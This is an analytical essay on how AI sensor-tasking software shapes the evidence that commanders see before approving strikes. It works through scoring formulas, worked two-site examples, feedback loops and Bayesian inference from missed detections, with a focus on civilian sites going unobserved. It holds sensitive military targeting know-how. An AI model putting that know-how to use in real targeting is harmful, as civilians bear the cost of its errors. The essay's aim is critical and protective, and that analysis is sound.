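# AI-directed sensor tasking and the evidence seen by those who approve strikes

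## From a choice of where to look to a decision to strike

AI-directed sensor tasking is the use of software to decide which drones, satellites and intercept receivers observe which places or signals, when, and for how long. These decisions determine what evidence a commander has when later approving or refusing a strike. If no sensor observed a building in the week a clinic moved into it, a commander who reads the file on that building carefully will still find no picture of patients.

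The wider job, which militaries call collection management, is to turn questions about an adversary or a place into orders for sensors and to track whether answers came back. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, says its purpose is to match the right sensors to the questions that bear on an operation's objectives. A sensor tasking is an order for a particular sensor to observe a particular place or signal at a particular time, and each resulting observation is a look. A tasking system is software that proposes or issues taskings, whether it is a conventional optimiser, a learned policy or an agent built on a language model. The approver is the commander or other official with authority to approve a strike. Approvers work from a target package, the file of images, reports and assessments that their staff give them.

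### One question, step by step

Suppose that staff at a headquarters want to know whether a certain building is in military use. In US practice, their question has to connect to something the commander has asked. Commanders keep a short list of priority questions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, advise them to assign sensors and analysts according to that list. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint and National Intelligence Support to Military Operations* (2017) describes how planners and analysts break each priority question into more specific ones until they reach a sign that a sensor can detect in a named area. For the building, the signs might be trucks at the gate after dark, a military radio transmitting from the roof, or armed men at the door. Staff can also ask for signs of civilian use, but only if someone thinks to do so. The result is a collection requirement, which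 is a stated question that sensors are to help answer, with a priority and a deadline.

A collection manager on the intelligence staff then checks that the new requirement doesn't duplicate an existing one and ranks it against the rest. In a US regional command, the head of intelligence has authority to validate, change or reject requirements for the whole theatre, and often does so through a board that includes operations staff. British practice is similar. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), which builds on NATO procedure, requirements staff return vague or unrealistic requests to the sender and compile the rest into a ranked list.

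To choose a sensor, staff compare what the target gives off with what each sensor can pick up, then allow for range, weather, terrain and enemy defences. They also add up the time it takes to select the sensor, send the order, prepare and carry out the mission, analyse the result and deliver the report. If the total runs past the deadline, they drop that sensor. For example, if a satellite passes over in nine hours and its data takes two hours to analyse, the report will arrive too late for a decision due in ten. The order then goes to the unit that operates the chosen sensor, and that unit makes the final choice of equipment.

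Analysts interpret what the sensor collects. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four levels of finding that a look can support, from weakest to strongest: detecting that something is present, recognising it as a motor vehicle, classifying it as a car, and identifying its make and model. The analysts' report goes back to whoever asked the question. That person and the collection manager decide together whether the report answers it, and can seek further coverage if it does not.

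Once targeting staff have identified the building as a potential target, they open an electronic folder on it and fill it in by stages, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Two checks may follow. In vetting, the intelligence agencies comment on whether the folder describes the target correctly. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against requiring it for every target because it strains the agencies' analysts. In validation, a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

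Staff then condense the folder into a brief. The Joint Chiefs want it to include four kinds of information: data from target development, the weapons required, the expected collateral damage, and the likelihood that the weapon will get through. They list no separate heading for the collection record, which logs what each sensor observed and when, and what staff requested but never received.

The joint force commander normally approves a ranked list of targets. If the expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, the defence secretary or the president decides. A faster procedure, called dynamic targeting, handles targets that turn up during the current day's operations. The United States defines "target" more narrowly than NATO does and reserves the right to apply its own doctrine in coalition targeting.

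### Which steps software can take over

Ten years ago there was a respectable case that software could do little of this. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, distinguished asking whether there is a vehicle at a location from asking what is happening there. He thought automation suited narrow questions, such as whether a radar return is an incoming missile. He argued that people had to steer the collection when a drone was filming an open-ended scene, because making sense of events as they unfolded was "a uniquely human skill".

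The staff's own procedure breaks the open-ended question about the building into narrow ones about trucks, radio and armed men. This makes Schaffner's objection much weaker, even if one accepts its assumptions. Software also now does some of the interpretive work that he reserved for people.

Flanagan, Lungulescu and Richey (2024), in *Rethinking Collection Management to Better Track Mobile Targets*, divide tasking into two jobs. An "orchestrator" works out when and where the next look would be most useful, and a "scheduler" finds a sensor to take it. People, software, or software supervised by a person can do either job. Their example is a ship, which needs occasional checks in port and somewhat more frequent checks on a straight course in open ocean. When it manoeuvres in crowded water, keeping custody of it, which means observing it often enough that its location stays known, requires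 frequent looks from different kinds of sensor.

Flanagan and colleagues propose agreeing such rules in advance for each combination of target, activity and conditions, and letting automated systems adjust the looks within those rules. They would rank competing looks partly by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from one more look. They suggest trying the approach first on commercial shipping. The proposal comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

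In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) examine a stage closer to the strike, the 72-hour cycle in which US air staff plan each day's missions. They think software could keep the target list current, allocate aircraft to missions in minutes and write the orders almost automatically. They would leave the choice of weapon for each target to experienced staff. The daily order also schedules surveillance aircraft, so a program that drafts it is also doing some sensor tasking. Their account is partly a forecast, but by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for the targeting software they take as their model. In one army corps, 20 people using that software did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

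Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco open with a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US forces in the Middle East: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A force can keep that promise and still have software do most of the work between the requirement and the package. The promise covers only the approval, not the choice of evidence the approver will rely on.

### Three ways evidence fails to reach the approver

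Sometimes nobody looked, because the requirement ranked too low, no suitable sensor was available, or cloud, a breakdown or enemy air defences stopped the mission. A manager may also have diverted the sensor partway through to protect troops under attack. In British practice, staff tell the requester when a requirement goes unmet because its priority was too low, and carry it into the next planning cycle if it still matters. But the person who approves the strike may be someone else, deciding weeks later, and learns of the failure only if someone records it in the package.

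In other cases a sensor recorded the relevant evidence, but it did not reach the people approving the strike. On most platforms, cameras and receivers collect more unrequested data than requested data, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns of an "inherent danger" that staff will discard the surplus. Access rules can also delay a finding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) allowed only designated organisations to alter the controlled records in the main US target database, though other contributors could submit corrections for those organisations to review. There are good reasons to guard against careless edits, but an analyst who noticed a clinic sign in an image might only have been able to request a correction.

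Having several copies of the same document causes the same problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners working from different versions of spreadsheets and slides because classification rules and poor communications prevent staff from using a shared master copy. If one office moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, which names protected places, another office may keep planning from the old version. They say this can lead to civilian harm and propose a single shared system as the remedy.

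Finally, a finding can be out of date by the time it reaches the approver. Flanagan and colleagues base their scheme on the premise that certainty about a target's location falls from the moment of the last look, at a rate that depends on the target's behavior and surroundings. Even when the target is a building, its use can change. If soldiers slept there in March but left by April, a sharp, correctly interpreted image from March would be misleading. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make some provision for this by saying that intelligence agencies should be able to raise their concerns again before a strike, especially if considerable time has passed since validation.

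Staleness and non-delivery are easy to confuse because both leave the approver with old information. In non-delivery, a newer finding exists on another network, and the remedy is to find it. If the March image is the latest anyone has, only a new observation will help. A tasking system most directly affects which places go unobserved and how old findings get, because it sets where sensors go and how often they return.

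### Visible gaps and correctable gaps

The harm a gap can do depends on whether the approver can detect and correct it. A gap is visible if the approver can detect it from the target package. It is correctable if the approver has the authority and time to order another look and a sensor is free to take it.

Age is the easiest gap to show, since a date on the image is enough. Looks that never happened are harder to detect, because an approver who sees six images of a building cannot tell whether staff asked for six or twenty unless the collection record comes with them. Even that record may not reveal a finding that failed to reach the approver. It could show that a drone filmed the building on 14 April but omit what an analyst saw in the film.

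Visibility in this sense depends only on what is in the file, so a busy approver may still miss what is visible. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that this could happen through automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. They fear that officers trained to double-check will stop doing so because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything".

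A gap can be corrected only if all three conditions hold at once. Authority is often the hardest to secure. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commanders can task their own sensors directly but must request others through the chain of command of the unit that controls them. Flanagan and colleagues write that by the time another authority approves such a request, "the target is likely gone".

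A second look at the building need not wait for the 72-hour air cycle. British procedure allows for deliberate tasking in the normal planning cycle, ad hoc tasking after the task list has gone out, and dynamic tasking during the mission. Dynamic tasking usually runs over secure chat, with an eight-line request, so a second look within the hour is possible in principle. It still needs a sensor, and diverting one means weighing the new look against scheduled targets that may have to be dropped.

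An approver who sees a gap in the evidence but cannot correct it can still wait, refuse, or strike knowing that something is missing. Which of these options are open depends partly on what the law requires an attacker to verify. A gap that could be corrected but that nobody sees is in some ways worse, because a drone may be circling ten minutes away and nobody has a reason to call it.

### People leave gaps too

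Militaries had to choose where to point their sensors before software was involved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that collection requirements have "generally outpaced" the sensors available. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, its collection managers work down a list of requirements in priority order until they run out of sensors, and set a threshold below which requirements go unmet.

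A hypothetical case shows why diligence cannot overcome the limit on observation time. Three drones that can each spend 12 hours a day over their area provide 36 hours of observation a day. Watching one suspected commander continuously takes 24 of those hours. The remaining 12 are enough to watch twelve buildings for an hour each, if flying between them takes no time. A thirteenth building goes unobserved, whether a person or an AI system draws up the schedule. Staff could drop the continuous watch and observe 36 buildings for an hour each, but they would probably lose track of the suspected commander.

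Human choices about where to point sensors are also biased. British managers try to fit in low-priority targets that a sensor will pass on the way to its main task. This uses the sensor efficiently, but a minor building beside a busy route may be observed while a more important one in the next valley is not. US doctrine warns managers against favouring a particular sensor or technique, presumably because some do. The national priorities that guide US collection also change slowly, and Flanagan and colleagues complain that they lack the real-time information needed to judge which observation matters most at a given moment.

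Unseen places are therefore not, by themselves, evidence against a tasking system. A fair test would give human managers and software the same sensors, requests and deadlines, then compare which places each leaves out and whether people can see and correct the gaps afterwards. Either might do better. When a requirement can only be partly met, a human manager talks to the staff concerned about whether a partial answer is still worth having, and a program may skip that conversation. On the other hand, British staff who redirect a sensor in mid-mission must record the decision, but they only have to add the detail afterwards "where possible". A program can log every observation it rejected with almost no extra effort, though it can also revise its plan faster than anyone could read the log.

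## What a tasking algorithm maximises, and which places it leaves unseen

A program that assigns sensors has to compare possible observations, so someone must first give it a way to score them. Engineers call the task of assigning sensors "sensor management". Hero and Cochran (2011), in *Sensor management*, define it as choosing which sensor to use at each moment to optimise some measure of performance. One of its first uses was in combat aircraft, where the scarce resource was the pilot's attention.

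Jenkins and Castañón's *Information-Based Adaptive Sensor Management for Sensor Networks* sets up the problem in a way that applies easily to targets on the ground. Each location on a known list holds an object of unknown type, and the program keeps a probability for every type at every location. Each look produces an imperfect report, which the program uses to revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. At each step, the program scores every pairing of a sensor with a location and picks the combination of pairings with the highest total score. In any combination, a sensor can observe only one location at a time, the location must be within its view, and no two sensors may observe the same location at once.

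### Scoring a look by information gain

According to *Inferential Moments of Uncertain Multivariable Systems* (2023), existing tools for choosing sensors typically maximise information gain or a close relative of it. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question where the probability of "yes" is p, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

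This comes to 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a look is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

gain = H(now) − [P("yes" report) × H(after "yes") + P("no" report) × H(after "no")]

The program can calculate this gain before the sensor looks, because it needs only the current probability and the sensor's error rate. The gain is high when the answer is uncertain and the sensor can reliably settle it. It doesn't depend on the subject of the question, so a bit of information about a parked truck counts as much as a bit about a hospital. Designers therefore multiply the gain by a priority weight, which staff set according to how much each target matters to them.

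### Two sites and one drone

Suppose one drone can look at one site per pass. Site A is a hillside that is 50% likely to hold a missile launcher, and staff have given it a weight of 10. Site B is a building that soldiers occupied some months ago. It is 95% likely to still be in military use and has a weight of 3. A look at either site gives the right answer 90% of the time.

At A the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Either report would make one answer 90% probable, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.53 bits. At B the uncertainty starts at only 0.29 bits, and a look removes 0.12 of them on average. After weighting, A scores 5.3 and B scores 0.35, so the program sends the drone to A. Even with a perfect sensor, B could score no more than 0.86.

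If the launcher stayed put, the drone would probably look at B soon. A second look at A would score 2.1. If the first two reports agreed, which would happen 82% of the time, a third look at A would score only 0.30, so the drone would go to B.

But launchers move, and if the probability at A drifts back to 50% between passes, A scores 5.3 every time and the drone never goes to B. A much smaller drift has the same effect. If the program is 95% sure about A, another look there still scores 1.2, more than three times B's score.

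The program should arguably let B's 95% fall with time, since soldiers leave buildings. That would raise B's score, but even at 50%, a look at B would score only 1.6 against A's 5.3. A second drone would go to B because of the rule against doubling up, but a real list may have dozens of mobile targets ahead of B.

### Scoring a look by the decision it serves

Another way to score a look starts from the decision that depends on it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea back at least to the statistician David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how far they reduced the expected loss from a decision. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give formulas for both scores. For decision value, each action has a utility in each possible state of the world, and the decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected utility. The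 value of a look is then:

value = expected utility of the best action after the look − expected utility of the best action now

A look that cannot change the action is worth nothing, however many bits it supplies.

Suppose the weights are the values of a correct strike, 10 at site A and 3 at site B. Holding fire scores 0. A strike on an empty hillside wastes a missile and scores −2, and a strike on B after the soldiers have left and a clinic has moved in scores −40.

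Without a look at B, a strike there has an expected utility of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 40 = 0.85. This is above zero, so the approver strikes. With a look, the approver strikes only if the report confirms military use, and the expected utility rises to 0.855 × 3 − 0.005 × 40 = 2.37. The look therefore adds about 1.5. At A, the same calculation gives 4.0 without a look and 4.4 with one, a gain of 0.4, so B now ranks first.

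| Score for one look | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Information gain × priority weight | 5.3 | 0.35 |
| Expected reduction in classification errors | 0.40 | 0 |
| Decision value, with the costs above | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The third row is a score that Jenkins and Castañón consider alongside information gain. It treats all errors as equally bad. At B it is exactly zero, because "military" remains the best guess whichever report comes back. Counting errors instead of bits therefore doesn't raise B's priority unless some errors are treated as worse than others.

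With the other figures unchanged, a look at B is worth more than a look at A once the harm of a mistaken strike at B exceeds about 15, or five times the value of a correct one. But if the harm of a strike on the empty hillside were 10, perhaps because shepherds use it, a look at A would be worth 4.0. A would then rank higher however great the harm at B, because a look at B is never worth more than about 2.3.

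Maximising decision value also fails to protect civilians if whoever sets the utilities puts the harm too low. If the harm at B were set below about 6, a look would have no decision value. The approver would strike even after a report that the soldiers had gone, because one such report from a 90% reliable sensor only lowers the probability of military use from 95% to 68%. If the harm were set above 57, the approver should refuse to strike on the present evidence, and a look would be useful because it might justify a strike.

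### Why designers still prefer bits

In *Information Theoretic Approaches to Sensor Management*, Hero and Kreucher (2008) make the strongest argument for maximising information gain. They want to separate collecting information from weighing risks, because a mission's priorities can change from finding a target to tracking it to identifying it, and a sensor manager that only gathers information doesn't need rebuilding each time. They call information gain a "near universal proxy", meaning that across a wide range of tasks it does nearly as well as a score designed for each one.

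They support this with simulations. In one, a sensor had to follow ten vehicles in a square five kilometres across, using tracks recorded at a US Army training exercise. When looks were chosen by information gain, the sensor needed 35 to track the vehicles as accurately as a fixed scanning pattern did with 750. A reduction that large would help a force short of sensors. But the simulated tracker started with the vehicles' true number and positions, and the test measured how well it followed them from there. It did not include a case like site B, where the building's location is known but its use is in doubt.

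Hero and Kreucher also derive upper and lower bounds on the expected loss in terms of information gain. The bounds are close together when the expected loss hardly depends on the sensor's latest report. For a strike on a building that may contain a clinic, the expected loss can depend heavily on that report, which can change the risk from acceptable to unacceptable.

The separation has a more basic weakness because it leaves the risk to a later stage. For a strike, that stage includes the approver, who considers the risk after the drone has already gone to A.

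Specialists have other doubts about such scores. In *A theoretical look at information-driven sensor management criteria* (2011), Aoki, Bagchi and colleagues thought that many experiments supported them but that the theoretical case was still inconclusive. *An analysis on metric-driven multi-target sensor management* (2021) says it is "not very clear" what maximising information gain means in practice. However, Jenkins and Castañón cite an earlier comparison that found little difference in performance between information-based and task-based schemes. The choice of score may well matter little when different errors do similar harm, but in the two-site example they do not.

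Krause and Guestrin proved that computing decision value is #P-complete, even for one of the simplest kinds of probability model. Nobody has an efficient exact method for this class of counting problems. This is a good reason not to calculate decision value for every possible look in a theatre of war, but it doesn't rule out a rough calculation for the few buildings about to be struck.

Someone would also have to state the harm of destroying a clinic in the same units used for destroying a launcher, and few officers would want to sign their name to that figure. But leaving it out is equivalent to setting it at zero, as the weighted score does for a mistaken strike on B.

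Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi (2025), in *Robust Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties*, show how to choose sensors when some errors are worse than others. In their example, mistaking a drone for a bird is worse than the reverse. Their method, which the US Navy helped fund, picks a set of sources that keeps the penalty for errors low even if an enemy disables some of them. However, their formulas require the penalties for each true state to add up to one. With only two states, this gives both errors the same penalty, so site B would need a modified version. They also prove that repeated looks cannot distinguish two states that produce the same readings on the chosen sensors, so another overhead image won't show whether a building is a barracks or a clinic if the two look identical from above.

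### Planning more than one look ahead

The drone in the example follows a greedy schedule, taking the best look available now and then recalculating. Suppose a convoy is about to enter a forest while an aircraft stands on a runway. A greedy program may look at the aircraft first because it offers slightly more information at that moment, and lose the convoy. A program that plans ahead by scoring whole sequences of looks would start with the convoy. Krause and Guestrin also consider conditional plans, in which each report determines the next look.

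Hero and Cochran say that greedy schedules often perform significantly worse than the best long-range plan. Designers use them anyway because the number of possible plans grows very fast. With 20 sites and 10 looks, there are about ten trillion sequences.

If each extra look adds less when others have already been taken, a greedy program is guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible total, according to *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012). But *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) warns that this result does not automatically extend to schedules that run over several time steps. It gives a guarantee of about 47% for such schedules, but only under strict conditions. One is that the target's motion has no random component, which is unlikely to hold for a launcher crew trying to avoid discovery.

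These guarantees apply to the total score, so a schedule could achieve the best possible total and never include B. In the two-site example, two looks at A are worth a total of 7.4 even if the launcher stays where it is, while one look at each site is worth 5.7. A program that planned both looks in advance would therefore send the drone to A twice, just as the greedy one does.

Hero and Cochran describe another shortcut, borrowed from the mathematics of slot machines. The program gives each site an index and points the sensor at the site with the highest one. In the simplest version this policy is provably the best, but the proof assumes that a look not taken now will be just as useful later, apart from a discount for delay. This assumption suits a search for a wreck better than a check on whether a building has changed hands. "Restless" versions allow a site to change while nobody is observing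 it.

### MITRE's proposal

In the scheme from Flanagan and colleagues at MITRE, an orchestrator selects the looks that would be most useful and a scheduler finds sensors for them. For looks within about the next hour, planning starts from the sensors known to be available. Further ahead, the target's position is less certain, so the orchestrator sets out a series of time windows with if-then conditions. For each window, it provisionally books one or more sensors to cover the area where the target is likely to be. The scheduler commits to the plan but settles the exact sensor, time and aim point only when the conditions are met. The plan changes if the target does something unexpected.

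Flanagan and colleagues would rank the looks by converting the US government's national intelligence priorities into numbers, then adjusting them for how threatening each target is at the time and for information gain. A launcher fuelling in its garrison before an announced exercise would rank well below the same launcher when an attack seemed likely. An urgent look at a moderately important target could displace a less urgent look at a more important target. Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts to agree on a common measure of intelligence value have failed.

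The objective is to maintain custody, and checking on site B doesn't help with that because a building stays where it is. Flanagan and colleagues suggest extending the scheme to fixed targets by defining each one's possible states, a tolerable level of uncertainty and limits on how often to look. For B, this would work only if staff included civilian use among the states and didn't already regard 95% as certain enough.

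The scheme limits the share of sensors it assigns to any one target, so A would not get every look. With a cap of 80%, one pass in five would be free for something else. However, the scheme considers additional lower-priority targets only after it has met its uncertainty thresholds for all the approved ones. In a war with many mobile launchers, that may seldom happen, and B could go unobserved unless an operator noticed and raised its weight.

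Flanagan and colleagues define information gain as the assessed value of collecting or the loss from not collecting, which is broader than the definition used in the formula. Their definition could include harm to civilians, but their example is the probability of detecting a moving target.

### When past finds attract future looks

This section has so far treated the weights as fixed, but in practice staff or software may raise an area's weight after looks there find something. The area then gets more looks, which produce more finds, and these seem to justify the higher weight.

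Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a loop of this kind in software that assigns police patrols. In their model, one officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. An urn holds red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other, and the colour of a ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

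The assumptions favour the software, because an officer who visits a neighbourhood finds crime at its true rate, and that rate never changes. But the software keeps only a count of crimes, and in the basic version it gets no data from neighbourhoods the officer doesn't visit.

Even so, the urn allocates visits wrongly. If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to each is random, and its distribution depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. That share therefore never shows that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, almost all visits eventually go to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate.

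Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation using police records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. With visits split between the two busiest areas, the busier one should have received 56.7% based on the estimated rates, but the urn model moved towards sending every visit there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not remove it.

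Their correction discards a larger share of finds from places that are visited more often. Suppose a drone flies over a northern district on 90 days and a southern one on 10, and finds a vehicle on one flight in ten in both. That gives nine finds in the north and one in the south. If the software discards 90% of the northern finds and 10% of the southern ones, it keeps an average of 0.9 from each, which correctly shows the districts as equal. In the Oakland simulation, this brought the share of visits close to the true figure. It also worked, with more noise, on the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing program.

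The model shows how a loop can arise, but it is not evidence that any military system has one. In a tasking system, a score based only on information gain works against such a loop, because a clear find lowers uncertainty and makes the next look there less valuable. The loop can arise only if finds raise a place's priority weight, or if the software has learned from past finds where to expect targets. An enemy can also respond to surveillance by moving, whereas crime rates in the model stay constant. Reports from informants and intercepts might serve the same function as residents' calls in the model, since they can come from places where no drone has flown.

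The correction may also be harder to apply to sensors. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if finds do not track the true rate, as could happen with a camera that often mistakes farm vehicles for launchers. They expect it to work with more than two areas but did not prove this. It also needs at least a few visits to every place. In the urn model, there is always some chance of visiting either neighbourhood, but a greedy scheduler may never send a drone to B, and then there are no finds to adjust. Reserving some looks for randomly chosen places would supply the missing visits. Even then, if the software counts only launchers and soldiers, finding a clinic at B will not lead it to send the drone back.

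### When a language model writes the question

People usually draw up the list of sites, the possible states of each site and the weights for a conventional optimiser, but an agent built on a language model can also do this. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes a $100 million prize from the US Defense Innovation Unit for software that directs autonomous vehicles from "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". It argues that language-model agents are the obvious way to build such software. These agents could switch sensors when data from one deteriorates, remember which sensors worked well in which conditions, and judge what level of confidence to accept, which also affects when they stop looking.

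Researchers already use language models to schedule satellites, often in combination with older methods. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) notes that space mission planning has mature solvers for individual types of problem, and that some recent projects use language models to design scheduling algorithms. *RSure-Agent* (2026) lists other projects in which agents turn customers' orders into satellite plans. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Adaptive Heuristic Search for Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a rule for choosing imaging tasks, a search program tests the rule, and the model revises it based on the results. Across six scenarios with 50 to 200 tasks, the total benefit was 4.3% to 9.6% higher than with the best competing method. A schedule can achieve a higher total benefit while leaving out the same low-value places every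 time.

The agent's interpretation of the request could affect site B more than its skill at scheduling. If a commander asks it to make sure that the building is still a valid target, the agent might consider only two possibilities, "soldiers present" and "building empty", and look for signs of activity. If a clinic has moved in, people walking in and out will count as evidence of soldiers, because the only alternative is an empty building. More looks would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

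The agent could instead try to determine who is using the building, including whether it is a clinic or a school. It might then choose a different sensor, or observe the building at midday, when patients arrive, rather than at night, when trucks do. Either reading of the commander's request is reasonable.

Staff officers can make the same omission, and an agent might make it less often. It could include a question about civilian use for every building on the list with almost no extra effort, and save the exact wording of each question. But officers can check a conventional optimiser's list of states once and reuse it, while an agent may write a new list for every request. An approver would need to see that list to know whether it included a clinic as a possibility.

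## What can and cannot be inferred from a selected set of looks

When software keeps sending a drone back to one hillside and skips a building, the resulting file covers the area unevenly. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that people can often still draw sound conclusions from such a file, even if someone chose each look based on what earlier looks had found.

### When the reasons for looking don't matter

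Rubin (1976), in *Inference and missing data*, worked out when an analyst with incomplete data may ignore the process that made it incomplete. For Bayesian reasoning he gave two conditions, which he described as the "weakest general conditions" for ignoring the process. The first is that the missing data are "missing at random", a misleading term, since nothing has to happen at random. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, explain Rubin's definition: given the data in hand, the probability of exactly these gaps must be the same whatever the missing data would have shown. The second is that whatever governs the selection must be "distinct" from the thing under study. For a Bayesian, this means that learning how the selection worked would not by itself change the estimate of what is at the site.

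A tasking system can meet both. Its choice of the next look depends on results it already has, and cannot depend on what an untaken look would have shown. If the reader has every result that went into the choice, the proof takes only a few lines. Let θ be the fact in question, such as whether soldiers occupy a building. Let y be the results the reader has, u the results that the untaken looks would have given, and m the pattern of looks taken and not taken. The probability of the whole record is:

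P(y, m | θ) = Σᵤ P(y, u | θ) × P(m | y, u)

Under the first condition, P(m | y, u) is the same for every u, so it can be written P(m | y) and moved outside the sum:

P(y, m | θ) = P(m | y) × Σᵤ P(y, u | θ) = P(m | y) × P(y | θ)

The factor P(m | y) does not involve θ, so it multiplies the probability of every possible θ by the same amount and cancels when Bayes' rule rescales those probabilities to add up to one. The reader therefore reaches the same answer as if someone had fixed the looks in advance.

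The second condition matters if the software has an adjustable setting, such as a priority weight, that the reader does not know. P(m | y) then also depends on the setting, but it still cancels if the setting carries no information about θ. The condition would fail if, for example, staff had raised the weight because of a secret report on the building.

For example, suppose a building is 50% likely to hold soldiers. Each drone pass produces a report of a soldier 50% of the time if soldiers are there and 10% of the time if they are not. The drone keeps returning until it gets such a report, which happens on the third pass. The two passes without a report make soldiers less likely, and all three results together put the probability at 61%. Stopping at the first report does not change this figure, which would be the same if staff had ordered exactly three passes and got the same results.

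The proof covers the probability that soldiers are in this particular building, but not how often a procedure goes wrong. The false-alarm rate is 10% per pass, but a drone that keeps flying until it gets a report will eventually get a false one at every empty building. Rubin set a stricter condition for inferences about long-run behaviour. Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners may take "ignorability" as general permission to forget that data are missing.

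### When the approver has less than the software had

The condition holds for the software in the example, which had all three results, but not for an approver whose target package contains only the image from the third pass. An approver who treats that image as a single ordinary look will put the probability of soldiers at 83% instead of 61%. If the first report of soldiers had come on the tenth pass, the correct figure would be under 3%, but the package would look the same.

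An approver who knows the stopping rule but not the number of passes should learn nothing from the image, because a drone with unlimited time will produce such an image whether or not soldiers are there.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US analysts noticed more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, but some of the apparent increase may have come from more frequent satellite imaging. If activity appears in ten of twenty images and later in twenty of forty, the rate has not changed, but someone who receives only the sightings cannot know that.

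The decision to stop looking can also carry information. Suppose an informant reports that the soldiers have left, and staff lower the building's priority so that no more drones go there. If the report stays on a restricted network, the approver has several images of soldiers followed by a gap. The gap is a clue that the soldiers may have gone, but the approver cannot distinguish it from a gap caused by cloud. In Rubin's terms, the gap is ignorable for the staff, who know why the looks stopped and learn nothing more from it, but not for the approver.

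### Four passes, no civilians seen

Even with a complete list of results, applying Bayes' rule also requires the probability of each result under each explanation. For a look that found nothing, this depends on how likely the look was to detect something if it was there.

Suppose civilians are 40% likely to be at a building, and four drone passes show none. Let d be the chance that one pass would reveal civilians who were there. If the passes are independent and never show civilians who aren't there, then:

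P(civilians present | none seen) = 0.4 × (1 − d)⁴ / [0.4 × (1 − d)⁴ + 0.6]

Suppose there is a 40% chance that civilians are present before any passes are made. If each daytime pass independently has a 30% chance of detecting civilians who are there, four passes would all miss them 24% of the time. Seeing no civilians in four passes would then lower the probability that they are present to 0.096 / 0.696, or about 14%. If each night pass has a 5% chance of detecting them, four passes would all miss them 81% of the time, and the probability would still be about 35%. "Four passes, no civilians seen" would be true in both cases. Lowering the probability below 5% would take eight daytime passes or fifty night passes, with no civilians seen in any of them.

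In target tracking, the standard name for this kind of evidence is negative information. *Verfeinerte Sensormodelle für Tracking-Anwendungen (Advanced Sensor Models for Tracking Applications)* explains that drawing conclusions from expected but missing detections depends on a model of how the sensor performs. Tischler and Vogt (2007), in *Data Fusion considering ‘Negative’*, noted that programs for combining sensor data did not use negative information by default. They proposed a map of the areas the sensors could see, so that a program could distinguish an empty patch of road from one that no sensor covered. They tested it in a traffic simulation with cars that share their observations.

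Staff may not know d well enough to give a single figure. *Target tracking in the framework of possibility theory* (2019) develops a tracking method for sensors whose detection probability is known only as a range. An approver can do a crude version of this by hand. If staff can say only that d was between 5% and 30%, the probability that civilians are present is between 14% and 35%.

### What the search for Flight 447 got wrong

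Wreck searchers have long used failed looks to calculate where a wreck is likely to be. Air France Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, and searchers failed to find it for two years. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they then calculated its likely location. They spread 75,000 points over the possible area, all with the same starting weight. For every failed search, they multiplied each point's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights. This is the four-pass calculation repeated for thousands of places. Searchers used the resulting map in 2011 and found the wreck within a week.

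Stone and colleagues set their detection rates partly by judgement. They capped every sensor's rate at 90%, because figures from manufacturers and operators had proved optimistic in past searches. They also considered whether detections might fail together. Two ships had listened for the beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders, and each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving a crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one when they passed close enough. If the beacons always shared the same fate, the chance was 72%. They gave more weight to the second possibility and settled on 77%.

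Drone passes can also all miss civilians for the same reason. A family sheltering in a basement will be out of sight on every pass. In the four-pass example, d might be 30% because 30% of families would be visible on every pass and the rest on none. After one blank pass, three more would then add no information, and the probability that civilians are present would stay at 32%.

Stone and colleagues made a different allowance for the first six days, when aircraft and ships found no floating debris. This seemed so unlikely under their assumptions that they gave a 70% chance to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. A similar allowance has a large effect on what can be inferred from the four daytime passes.

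| What is known about the four passes | Probability that civilians are present |
|---|---|
| Daytime, d = 30%, passes independent | 14% |
| Daytime, d = 30%, the same people hidden every time | 32% |
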